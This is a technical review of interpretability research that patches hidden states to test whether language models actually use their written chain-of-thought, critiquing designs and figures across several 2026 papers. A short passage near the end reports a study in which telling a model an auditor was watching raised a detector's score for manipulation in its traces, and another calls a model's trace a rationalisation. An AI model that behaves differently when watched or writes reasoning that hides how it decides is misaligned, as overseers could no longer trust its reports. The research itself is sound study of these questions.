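*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-20B for a different task, in which detecting a wrong number should change the outcome. The model had to grade mathematical solutions that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning, such as a missing step. Models often accept such solutions. Claude Fable 5, the best of nine leading models in the study, caught 83.4% of them.

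The researchers took solutions that GPT-OSS-20B had wrongly accepted and raised the final answer by 1. They saved the hidden states at the new answer, placed them in the run with the original solution and let the model write its evaluation. The patched tokens belong to the solution in the prompt, not to the model's own reasoning. The verdict changed from correct to incorrect at these rates:

| Model | New answer in the text | Patch in all layers | Patch in one layer |
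|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% (layer 16) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% (layer 15) |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% (layer 19) |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% (layer 72) |

A text edit and a patch in all layers should have almost the same effect here, because the text before the answer is identical in both runs and later tokens attend to the same states. The Qwen results agree with this, so the 14-point gap in GPT-OSS-20B is hard to explain except by implementation details.

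Any disruption that makes the model reject a solution would also count as a flip, but in at least one example the patch transferred the specific number. The solution in the prompt gave the first term as $21a^5$. After the patch, the model wrote that the student had put $22a^5$ and rejected the solution for that reason.

When Sun and colleagues patched GPT-OSS-20B one layer at a time, patches at early layers gave high flip rates. They point out that an early patch is much like replacing the token itself. In Kang and colleagues' additions, early patches on the same model mostly failed. Error detection could explain both results, because detecting a wrong number makes a grader reject the solution but makes a model doing its own sum not use the number. The low rate at layer 16 is weaker evidence for this explanation, since later tokens may have picked up the original answer from the layers below.

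## Word problems: moving reasoning states into a run that answers directly

In most of the experiments so far, both runs contained a written trace, and the patch moved a hidden state from one trace to the other. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* removes the trace from the receiving run. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas asked whether a single hidden state from a model's written reasoning is enough for the model to solve a problem it usually gets wrong when it has to answer directly.

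The experiment uses the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily income. The model is told to reason step by step in the source run, and to give only the final number in the receiving run, which uses the same question.

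The researchers saved the hidden states of every token in the trace at about half the layers. They then inserted one state at a time at the last token of the receiving run's prompt, at the layer it came from, and let the model write freely from there. They chose the last token, from which the model predicts the first word of its output, because a pilot with 64 questions showed the largest effects there.

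| Share of questions | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without a trace | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with a trace | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row shows what Mehrafarin and colleagues call patch recoverability. It includes questions that the model got wrong in its own trace. LLaMA had 211 of these, and some patch led to the correct answer for all but six. The researchers conclude that a trace can contain the information needed to solve a problem even when it ends in a wrong answer.

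This design can't produce a predicted flip because both runs have the same question and therefore the same correct answer. A correct answer after a patch may have come from the patched state, or the model may have solved the problem itself afterwards, since later tokens can still attend to the question in the prompt.

### What 99.5% means

A GSM8K trace by LLaMA has about 180 tokens, which across 16 layers makes nearly 2,900 patches per question. A question counts as recovered if any one of them succeeds. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 0.2% per patch would be enough to recover 99.5% of questions. They aren't independent, because neighbouring states have similar effects, but the calculation shows how rarely a patch has to succeed.

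The researchers also need the correct answer to know which patch worked. The paper lacks a fairer baseline, which would draw 2,900 random samples from the direct-answer run and count a question as solved if any of them was right.

One of the paper's own examples shows how a lucky answer can count as a success. James buys candles for his two sons, who are 12 and 8, at $3 for a pack of five. LLaMA's trace ended in a wrong answer, but after a patch from the word "pack" in layer 3, the model wrote only "12", which is correct. The older son's age is also 12, so the model could have copied the number from the question.

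The success rate of individual patches is much more informative. The researchers calculate it for each question and then average over questions, so that long traces don't count for more:

| Source of the patched state | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| First quarter of the trace | 33.6% | 36.0% |
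| Second quarter | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Third quarter | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Last quarter | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers that go into calculations | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| No patch | 8.7% | 19.8% |

Averaged over the four quarters, patching succeeds 26% of the time in LLaMA and 29% in Qwen. Both rates are higher than in the unpatched runs, but the gain is smaller in Qwen, which answers correctly almost 20% of the time without patching.

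Surprisingly, the state at a written result is one of the least useful to patch in these word problems, although written results were the best place to patch in chained equations. In Qwen, patching this state does worse than no patch. Verbs, which contain no numbers, work best. The success rate also falls towards the end of the trace, even though the model has computed more by then.

Part of the reason may be that most written results are intermediate. If researchers patch the state for the 13 in "16−3=13" into a run that must give one number, the model may answer 13, which is the wrong answer to the problem about Janet's eggs. Researchers could test this by counting how often the answer equals the patched number, but the paper doesn't report that count.

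### Carrying the result or restarting the reasoning

Mehrafarin and colleagues say that the states encode "task-solving information". This could mean that the states carry the result, or some intermediate values, which the receiving run then uses. Or they may make the model start writing out a solution despite its instructions, so that it solves the problem again from the question. Mehrafarin and colleagues don't test these explanations against each other, so the comparison below is an analysis of their figures.

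The researchers sorted LLaMA's outputs after each patch by type. The shares in this table are averages over the four quarters of the trace:

| Output after the patch | Share of patches | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 15% | 62.5% |
| Equations with little or no prose | 18% | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 7% | 36.6% |
| Bare answer | 40% | 10.8% |
| Noise, nothing, or text without an answer | 19% | 0% to 3% |

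When the patched model gives a bare answer, it is right only 10.8% of the time, close to the unpatched model's 8.7%. If the state carried the result, the model should be able to give it straight away. Multiplying the two columns shows that the model writes out working in about 83% of all successful patches.

The small advantage of bare answers comes from the end of the trace. When the patched states come from the first three quarters, bare answers are right 8.4% to 9.1% of the time, which is no better than without a patch. For the last quarter, this rises to 15.3%. That quarter includes the tokens where the trace states its answer, so some of these patches probably carry the answer itself.

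These percentages don't all come from the same questions. LLaMA may be more likely to write a full solution when the problem is easy, which would exaggerate the gap between full reasoning and bare answers.

Comparing success rates across layers provides evidence that doesn't depend on sorting outputs. Of the layers tested in Qwen, the final layer has the highest patching success rate, at 35.3%. No layer comes after it, so the patch can't change the keys and values that later tokens read. It can only change the first token of the output, to whatever came next in the trace. Patching the final layer is therefore the same as making the model start its answer with one given word from the trace.

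In one LLaMA example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. LLaMA's trace gave his profit as $120,000. After a patch from the word "increases" at layer 32, the last layer, the model wrote that the house was now worth $200,000 and correctly gave the profit as $70,000. A patch at that layer can supply only the next word of a sentence about the house's value, so it can't have carried the $70,000 answer.

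This also explains why verbs work so well. At a verb, the model was about to continue a sentence, and after the patch it often does so. After a patch from the word "splitting", for example, LLaMA explained what splitting a restaurant bill means and then calculated the share. Patches from verbs led to full written reasoning 30.4% of the time, while patches from numbers led to bare answers 69% to 81% of the time.

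The best evidence for a restart may come from a search for the combination of layer and relative position in the trace that recovered the most questions. When the model had enough room to write, one location in the first quarter of the trace recovered 80% of them, while no single location in the later quarters recovered more than 24%. The 80% is close to the 84.6% that LLaMA reaches with an ordinary trace, although the model has usually done little of the calculation that early. Selection also affects the 80% much less than the 99.5%, because the location is the same for every question.

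When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter did best, but only after a search over at least 50 locations. With so few tokens, the patched state has to supply most of the answer, and states that can do this aren't in predictable locations.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) independently supports the restart explanation. When researchers strengthened one or a few internal features at the first generation step in six models, the models wrote coherent reasoning even though the prompt asked for a direct answer. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning seems to be only one of several ways to start it.

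Mehrafarin and colleagues argue that the content of the patched state matters, because even when a patch from a number leads to full written reasoning, that reasoning is right much less often than after a patch from a verb. So the state does more than switch written reasoning on, but it need not contain a solution. A number taken out of its context can be a bad start for a new calculation, whereas "find the number of pears" is a good one.

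### Wrong traces and random vectors

The restart explanation suggests that patching corrected some wrong answers by making the model solve the problem again. One question asks how long 720 grams of food will last if Imma feeds her three cats 60 grams each twice a day. LLaMA's original solution left out the number of cats and gave an answer of six days. When the researchers patched in a state from the word "need", the 13th or 14th token of that trace, the model wrote a new solution that included all three cats and gave the correct answer of two days.

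At such an early token, the original run had hardly begun to solve the problem, so it probably had not already worked out the correct answer and then lost it. More likely, the patch gave the model a second attempt with different wording, and this time it made no mistake.

Successful patches were less common in traces that ended in a wrong answer. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect trace, the correct one has the higher share of successful patches 82% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that a failed trace contains less usable information. Question difficulty could also explain it, since a restarted solution is also more likely to fail on a hard question.

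The control with random vectors tests something else. The researchers took successful patches and rotated each state $h$ away from its original direction without changing its length:

$$\tilde h = \|h\|\left(\alpha\,\hat h + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\hat u\right)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the direction of the original state, $\hat u$ is a random direction at right angles to it, and $\alpha$ sets how similar the new state is to the old one. 67.0% of the patches still worked at $\alpha=0.5$, and 20.7% worked at $\alpha=0$, where the direction was completely random.

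So the content of the vector matters. But a random vector contains neither the result nor the start of a sentence, so the control can't separate the two explanations. The control also covers only about 65,000 patches that had already succeeded, from 100 questions. Easy questions supply more of these patches than hard ones, and some easy questions are ones LLaMA can answer without a patch, so some of the 20.7% may reflect what the model could do anyway. The 65,000 successes average 650 per question out of roughly 2,900 attempts, which gives another estimate of the patch success rate, about 23%.

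### Probes and directions on 25 tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the work to 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, using the same models. Besides GSM8K, the tasks include logic puzzles, questions about dates, film recommendations and yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. The researchers called a state "recovering" if patching it into the direct-answer run gave the correct answer, and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

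They then trained a separate linear probe for each task and layer to distinguish the two kinds of state. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. On questions held out from training, the average score was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

A probe could do fairly well just by detecting how early a state comes in the trace, since early states recover more often. To check this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. These scored only about 0.55 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Qwen. They ran no similar check for the kind of word. Verbs did far better than numbers on GSM8K, so the probes may partly detect whether the model is about to continue a sentence.

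The probes also worked to some extent on tasks they had not been trained on. In LLaMA, they averaged 0.71 on another task of the same type, such as a second arithmetic task, and 0.65 on a task of a different type.

The researchers also used the labels to change the model's answers. For each question $q$, they averaged the recovering states to get $c_q^+$ and the failed states to get $c_q^-$, and combined them into a direction:

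$$d_q = c_q^+ - \lambda\, c_q^-$$

The best results came with $\lambda=0.5$. They then took the state $z$ at the last token of the direct-answer prompt and rotated it towards this direction, once, before the model wrote anything:

$$z \leftarrow \|z\|\,\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)\,\hat z + \sin(t\theta)\,\hat d_q}{\sin\theta}$$

The hats denote vectors of length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. At $t=0$ the state is unchanged. At $t=1$, the setting for the main results, the state points along $d_q$ but keeps its original length. The researchers rotated the state at layer 29 of LLaMA and layer 25 of Qwen, both close to the output.

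| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no rotation | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning, no rotation | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated towards the average recovering state | 80% | 82% |
| Rotated towards $d_q$ | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated towards the average failed state | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated towards the average $d_q$ of the whole task | 46% | 50% |

After a rotation towards $d_q$, the models wrote 19 tokens per question on average, compared with 197 (LLaMA) and 245 (Qwen) for ordinary written reasoning. LLaMA also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had failed both with and without a trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that written reasoning isn't the shortest way to reach this accuracy. However, finding each direction takes a lot of compute, because it requires the full trace and a separate patched run for every token in it.

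### How the correct answer enters each direction

The researchers label the states by comparing the patched answers with the answer key, so each direction contains information from the key. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, some patches make the model answer "yes" and others "no". If the correct answer is yes, the "yes" states are labelled as recovering and the "no" states as failed. The direction is then roughly the average "yes" state minus half the average "no" state, and a model rotated towards it will tend to answer "yes". If the correct answer were no, the same states would swap labels and the direction would lead the model to answer "no".

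This procedure does not require the model to have computed the answer. When the answer is a single word or letter, some direction near the output will almost certainly make the model give the correct one, and the researchers can use the answer key to find that direction.

Qwen's results on Causal Judgement, a set of yes-or-no questions about what caused an event, fit this explanation. The probe scored 0.52, so it could hardly tell recovering and failed states apart, as expected if recovering states are the "yes" states on some questions and the "no" states on others. Yet rotating towards $d_q$ raised accuracy from 56% to 86%, while written reasoning reached only 55%. A direction built separately for each question can use the key even when recovering states have nothing in common across questions.

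If the key contributes more when there are only two possible answers, the directions should look best on such tasks. In Qwen they do:

| Type of answer | Tasks | Qwen: written reasoning | Qwen: $d_q$ | LLaMA: written reasoning | LLaMA: $d_q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, true or false | 6 | 80% | 91% | 78% | 90% |
| A number | 3 | 86% | 81% | 77% | 86% |

LLaMA's directions score higher than its written reasoning on both types. With numerical answers, a direction can't succeed by choosing between two options, but the labels still help. A GSM8K trace gives the researchers about 170 patched runs per question at one layer, and they use the labels to select runs that reached the correct answer. Ordinary written reasoning gets one attempt and no selection, so it isn't fair to compare its 69% with the directions' 85%.

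The average failed state is meant as a control, since it comes from the same trace and layer and differs only in its label. But the answer key determines that label, so the control is built from states already known to have failed to produce the correct answer. On true-or-false questions about logical expressions, LLaMA got 7% correct with this control, while guessing would give about 50%. Unreadable outputs must account for some of this gap, because the researchers also counted a patch as failed if the model gave no answer.

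They list the dependence on the answer key as a limitation. When they trained a model to predict the direction from the prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of the direct-answer run. A further test would be to choose a wrong option for each question and build the direction as if that option were correct. If the model then gave the wrong option about as reliably as it had given the correct one, the directions would be transmitting the label rather than revealing a solution.

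### What remains after averaging over a task

Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task removes most of what is specific to any one of them. The average direction brought no overall gain, which the researchers take as evidence that each question needs its own. But the two tasks that most require written calculation were an exception:

| Task | Model | Direct answer | Average direction | Each question's own direction | Written reasoning |
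|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 9% | 32% | 86% | 85% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 44% | 83% | 90% |
| Multistep arithmetic | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 82% | 66% |
| Multistep arithmetic | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 44% | 74% | 89% |

No other task gained more than ten points in either model. This is expected if the average keeps a general tendency to start calculating but loses the individual answers, because starting to calculate helps little on tasks where the answer is a letter. The average direction comes from the same questions it is tested on, but each of the 1,319 questions can contribute very little of its own answer. The 32% on GSM8K is therefore better evidence of a restart than the 86%.

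The outputs after a rotation towards $d_q$ support the same conclusion. On logical expressions, LLaMA wrote only three tokens, enough for just an answer. On GSM8K it wrote 39, typically a short calculation such as "$21 + $50 = $71". The models do best when the intervention is applied only at the start. Applying the rotation at every token, with the average recovering state as the target, reduced accuracy to 6%.

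### Swapping features before any reasoning exists

An earlier experiment moved something similar between prompts without using a written trace. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) gave GSM8K questions in two formats to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. One prompt began with three solved examples that showed every step, and the other contained only the question.

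They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. They took the layer 2 hidden state at the last token of each prompt and replaced some of the plain prompt's features with those from the prompt with examples. They converted the result back into an ordinary hidden state and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

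In the larger model, swapping the two features that differed most raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 2.5 to 3.2, making that answer about 12 to 25 times more likely. In the smaller model, the swaps did not reliably raise it and often lowered it. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompting for step-by-step reasoning gives larger models a more useful internal structure.

However, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most. The researchers suggest that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. This is hard to reconcile with their control, which they describe as drawing features at random from the whole dictionary. Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, so swapping a few random ones should usually change almost nothing. Some of the gain may instead come from passing the state through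 the autoencoder, which reproduces it imperfectly.

The experiment also provides little evidence about written reasoning, because the patched state comes from the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It can show that solved examples put a model into a different state, but not that later tokens use anything in a reasoning trace.

### States from a different question

If a patch mainly restarts reasoning, a state from another question's trace should also help. Mehrafarin and colleagues didn't try this. The closest test is in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, where Dura, Öztürk and Tekir gave the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B 32 simple word problems from the SVAMP dataset. The model solved 21 with written reasoning and 10 without.

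The researchers saved the outputs of individual attention heads at each token of the trace and inserted them into a direct-answer run just after the words "The answer is". They then compared the model's next-token predictions with those it made at the same point after a full trace. The difference is scored from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.69 for completely different ones.

Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so the researchers selected up to three heads for each part of speech in the trace, such as verbs or nouns, and patched them all together. This reduced the average difference from 0.3865 to 0.2415. States from a different, randomly chosen problem also reduced it, but by less. Random activations didn't produce the same improvement.

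In some cases the other problem's states were more useful. For one addition problem, patching with its own states lowered the probability of the answer from 27.7% to 21.9%, while patching with states from a subtraction problem raised it to 55.2%. The subtraction states can't have carried the result of the addition, because the addition problem wasn't part of the run they came from.

But the model had no chance to restart its written reasoning either, because the researchers measured only the next token. The states may have made it rely more on the numbers in the question, or they may have changed something as superficial as the expected answer format. Predictions can become more similar to those after a full trace without the correct answer becoming more likely.

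How Dura and colleagues chose the heads also favours their method. For each problem, they picked the heads that most reduced the difference, then reported the difference with those heads patched. They did the same with states from other problems, so the selection used information about the problem being tested. The random activations were also selected, but from only one candidate per head, whereas the real traces had one for each part of speech.

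When the researchers switched off the selected heads during written reasoning, the model solved none of the 32 problems, compared with 12 when they switched off the same number of random heads. But switching off the selected heads also reduced accuracy on plain sums such as "14+312=" from 34.4% to 9.4%, while switching off random heads made no difference. So the selected heads are not specific to written reasoning, and some of them probably do ordinary arithmetic.

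The GSM8K experiments lack a control that would be simple to add. Researchers could take the state at a word such as "find" or "need" from one question's trace and patch it into the direct-answer run of a different question. If patches restart reasoning, this should succeed nearly as often as patching in a state from the question's own trace, and the written solution should use the numbers from the question in the prompt. If patches carry results, the patched run should do no better than an unpatched one.

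## Yes-or-no and factual questions: traces the answer barely depends on

Written reasoning often helps less with general knowledge than with logic or arithmetic. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested Qwen3-32B with and without a trace. With the trace, accuracy rose from 32% to 89% on the analytical reasoning part of a law school admission test, but only from 71% to 78% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

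The effect also depends on the model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on the traces of a larger reasoning model, scored 47% on the same StrategyQA questions without a trace and 78% with one. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a close relative, scored 69% without a trace, so the distilled model probably has the knowledge but seems to have learned to rely on writing out its reasoning.

A model that can usually answer without a trace may make little use of the one it has. *Bypassing the Rationale* tests this by overwriting the trace's hidden states with states from a run that has no trace, then measuring how much less likely the answer becomes. This reverses the design used for word problems, which moves trace states into a direct-answer run.

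### The CoT Mediation Index

The researchers prepared two prompts for each question, one with a trace and one without. At each layer $\ell$, they replaced the hidden states at the trace tokens with states from the prompt without a trace. They then measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. If it rose, they recorded a drop of 0.

As a control, they patched an equal number of random tokens outside the trace and averaged the drop over eight draws. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) compares the two drops:

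$$\mathrm{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{trace},\ell} - \Delta_{\text{control},\ell})}{\max(\Delta_{\text{trace},\ell} + \Delta_{\text{control},\ell},\ \tau_{\text{den}})}$$

The constant $\tau_{\text{den}}$ stops very small denominators from inflating the score. If the two drops together are below another floor, $\tau_{\text{drop}}$, the researchers set the score to 0.

Suppose patching the trace lowers the answer's log-probability by 1.2, which leaves the answer 30% as likely as before, and the control lowers it by 0.4. The score is then (1.2−0.4)/(1.2+0.4) = 0.5.

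Drops of 0.12 and 0.04 would also give a score of 0.5 if they cleared the floors, although the answer would become only 11% less likely. The score is a ratio of two drops, so it doesn't measure how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers call 1−CMI the bypass score, but a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the answer came from outside the trace. To estimate that share, one would have to compare the drop from the patch with the drop from deleting the whole trace.

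### Scores on StrategyQA

The paper's heatmaps cover 20 StrategyQA prompts per model. In this table, the mean is over all prompts and layers, and the last column comes from dividing the mean by the share of scores above zero:

| Model | Mean CMI | Scores above zero | Average of those scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% | 0.46 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% | 0.65 |
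| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% | 0.68 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 5.14% | 0.88 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94% | 0.71 |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 2.66% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 2.66% | 0.40 |
| phi-1.5 | 0.0092 | 1.25% | 0.74 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% | about 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0% | – |

So the ranking mostly reflects how often a model gets a nonzero score. Qwen3-8B has 720 scores, from 20 prompts and 36 layers. Its figures are consistent with one score near the maximum and 719 zeros, in which case one more prompt with such a score would double its mean.

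The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, including the number of layers (32) and the layers with an effect (29 to 31). Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers, so someone probably copied the phi-2 row by mistake. The paper also says Phi-3.5-mini-instruct has 36 layers, but it has 32, so the other labels are less trustworthy too.

DialoGPT-large is an odd choice for a study of reasoning, because Microsoft trained it in 2019 to imitate Reddit conversations. Its scores are above zero only in the three lowest layers, where patching is close to swapping the words themselves.

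The researchers suggest that training for reasoning strengthens a model's use of the trace, because Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also had such training and are at the bottom of the table. The researchers also suggest that the routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, spreads the use of the trace over more layers, but they tested only one such model.

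### Misconceptions and word problems

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. For ten of them, the researchers calculated the score for the true answer and for a popular false one. Of the 20 scores, 17 were exactly 0, and the highest was 0.0092. They conclude that the model looks up its answer directly rather than deriving it from the trace.

This experiment can't support that conclusion, because its "trace" was only the cue "Let's think step by step", with no reasoning after it. The researchers also used noise here rather than states from a prompt without a trace.

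For one question, the score was 0.0092 for the false answer and 0.0015 for the true one. The paper interprets this as the model rationalising a wrong answer it prefers. But in the paper's own figures, the model gave the true answer a higher log-probability (−25.6) than the false one (−46.3).

On GSM8K, questions with more arithmetic steps tended to score higher. That would make sense if models relied more on the trace for calculations they can't do internally. However, the researchers ran this test only on DialoGPT-large and supplied the worked solutions themselves. A solution normally ends with its result, so a model that can't do the arithmetic could still copy the answer. Longer problems also have longer solutions, so each patch replaces more tokens.

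### What a score of zero can mean

*Bypassing the Rationale* acknowledges that a low score doesn't prove the model ignored the trace, because later tokens may have taken information from it at layers below the patched one. This could explain zeros in the upper layers, but not why Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer, since a patch at the lowest layer should replace nearly everything later tokens can get from the trace. The Qwen3-4B result must have another explanation, and there are at least four possibilities.

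The simplest explanation is that the model didn't need the trace, because it could answer from the question and its own knowledge. The researchers call this bypass. Even then, the patch shows only that the trace was unnecessary, and the model may still have used it.

The model may also have been too confident for the score to show a change. Suppose the answer's logit is 10 above that of its only serious competitor, and a patch cuts this lead to 5. The answer's log-probability falls by less than 0.007, which might not exceed the floor. The StrategyQA traces consist of facts and reasoning steps from the dataset, which probably make the answer obvious to a capable model. This could be why phi-4 and the larger Qwen models score so low.

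The trace may also have made the reference answer less likely. Patching it would then make that answer more likely, which the researchers count as a drop of 0, the same score they would give a trace the model didn't use.

Finally, the patch may have missed most of the trace. The method copies each state from the same token position in the prompt without a trace, which is shorter. For example, one of the paper's test questions asks for (23+17)×3. The trace works out 40 and then 120, while the prompt without a trace goes straight from the question to "Final answer: 120". The first few trace tokens therefore receive states from that phrase, possibly including those of the answer itself. The tokens of the two calculations have no counterpart to copy from, so if the code leaves them unchanged, the calculations remain intact after the patch.

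The same alignment weakens the control. The question comes before the trace, so its tokens have the same hidden states in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. Only control tokens after the trace can cause a drop. This weakness would tend to make scores too high, so it can't explain the zeros, but the control hardly tests the harm done by patching in a state from another run.

### Two results for Qwen3-4B

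In the multi-hop lookup task, patching a stated step in Qwen3-4B's trace produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. On StrategyQA, the same model has a CMI of zero. The two experiments have little in common besides the model:

| | Lookup | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Facts needed | Invented, all in the prompt | General knowledge |
| Author of the trace | Qwen3-4B | The dataset |
| Patched tokens | One stated name | The trace |
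| Source run | A trace with a different name at that step | A prompt without a trace |
| Text after the patch | The model writes it | Fixed |
| Layers | Layer 8 | Mean over all 36 |
| Score | Share of predicted answers | Ratio of losses |

Averaging over layers lowers a score but doesn't explain a score of zero. If the flip rate in the lookup task stayed at 77% up to layer 8 and then fell steadily to zero at layer 20, its mean over all 36 layers would still be about 30%.

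The type of score is also unlikely to be the main cause. When a patch makes the model switch to another name, the old answer must have lost a lot of probability, so a loss-based score would reflect the change. As a rough illustration, putting the lookup task's flip rates for stated steps (76.9%) and random positions (11.3%) into the CMI formula gives 0.74.

That leaves the task, the trace and the source of the patch. In the lookup task, Qwen3-4B has to find every fact in the prompt, and writing down each step makes that easier. For a question about Aristotle, it already has most of the facts. The source of the patch matters because inserting a different name gives the model a new value to use, whereas overwriting a trace with states from a prompt that has no trace mainly removes information. The model can often recover that information from the question.

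The easiest way to test these explanations is to delete the trace, using only the two existing StrategyQA prompts, and measure how the answer's log-probability changes. If it doesn't change, the measured effect of zero is probably correct. If it drops sharply, the patch isn't removing the trace's influence.

Researchers could also patch the names in the lookup traces with states from a prompt without a trace, still at layer 8. Patching in a different name at the same place usually changes the answer, so a score near zero would show that this kind of patch can miss steps the model uses. A high score would suggest that the zero on StrategyQA is due to the task or the supplied trace.

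The reverse experiment would test for a predicted flip on a general-knowledge question. Suppose the question is whether Aristotle could have used a telescope, and Qwen3-4B writes that he died in 322 BC. Patching in a state from a trace about Isaac Newton, who died in 1727, should change the answer from no to yes. The patch could also cause that change just by disrupting the model, so researchers would need a control, such as patching in the date of Plato's death, which should leave the answer at no.

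Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane prefer predicted flips because a loss can't show that a step carries its stated content into the answer. A loss-based score is still useful for ordinary questions, where nobody knows which answer a changed step should produce, and it can detect effects too small to change the answer.

### A stronger claim in the first version

The paper's first version, from February 2026, had a more categorical title, *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*. In it, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) called their central finding negative and wrote that answers are often "causally independent" of the trace's content. They reported scores near zero on many factual questions and up to 0.56 on some logic problems.

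That version also studied deception, combining the patching test with a detector that searches traces for signs of manipulation. Telling a model that an auditor was watching raised its average detector score by 5.10 points, which the researchers contrasted with the low CMI on factual questions. But a trace can contain more suspicious wording without having any more or less influence on the answer, so each measurement is weak evidence about the other.

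The revised abstract makes the more moderate claim that reliance on the trace varies between models and tasks and that behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. The caveat about lower layers is also new, and it matters a great deal for the original title because a model that uses its trace in the lower layers can still have a low score at most layers. The revised paper still calls the trace decorative in its appendix on TruthfulQA, where the evidence is weakest.

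Some of the test questions also make a low score unsurprising. One question is which country Paris is the capital of, and the trace includes the fact that Paris is the capital of France. A model that knows this doesn't need the trace, so the result provides little evidence about harder questions.

### Corrupting one step at a time

A different loss-based score uses text edits. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced an error into one step of a trace, deleted everything after it and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their measure of confidence is the margin $LD$, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative, divided by a constant for each model. Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD) is the percentage of this margin that the corruption removes:

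$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the clean margin is 4, NLDD is 75 when the margin falls to 1, 150 when it falls to −2 (so that another answer is ahead), and −50 when it rises to 6. The researchers introduced the constant to make models comparable, but it cancels out because it divides both margins. Dividing by the clean margin puts the models on a common scale.

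They tested three models on 100 problems per task. PrOntoQA asks true-or-false questions about invented creatures:

| Model | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models got at least 99% of these problems right with an intact trace, so equally accurate models can respond very differently to a corrupted trace. In every model, answers to the true-or-false questions again depended less on the trace than answers to the word problems did, though the difference was small in DeepSeek-Coder.

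The deleted steps complicate this comparison. In a word problem, they usually include the step that states the answer, so a score of 96 may show that the model needed the rest of the solution, not that it used the corrupted number. The researchers acknowledge that truncation mixes two effects and note that a low score can mean the earlier steps were already enough.

Gemma's score of −52.5 means it became more confident in the correct answer when its trace was corrupted and cut short. Ye and colleagues call this "anti-faithful" and conclude that Gemma had already computed its answer and that the trace is a rationalisation. But a trace with no influence would score 0, so the negative score is evidence that the trace does affect the answer, in the wrong direction. Under CMI, such an effect would have scored 0.

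The wording of the corruption may be part of the cause. In one example, the researchers changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". If the correct answer is "false", an extra negation could easily make a model more confident in that answer. Separate scores for "true" and "false" answers would show whether this happened.

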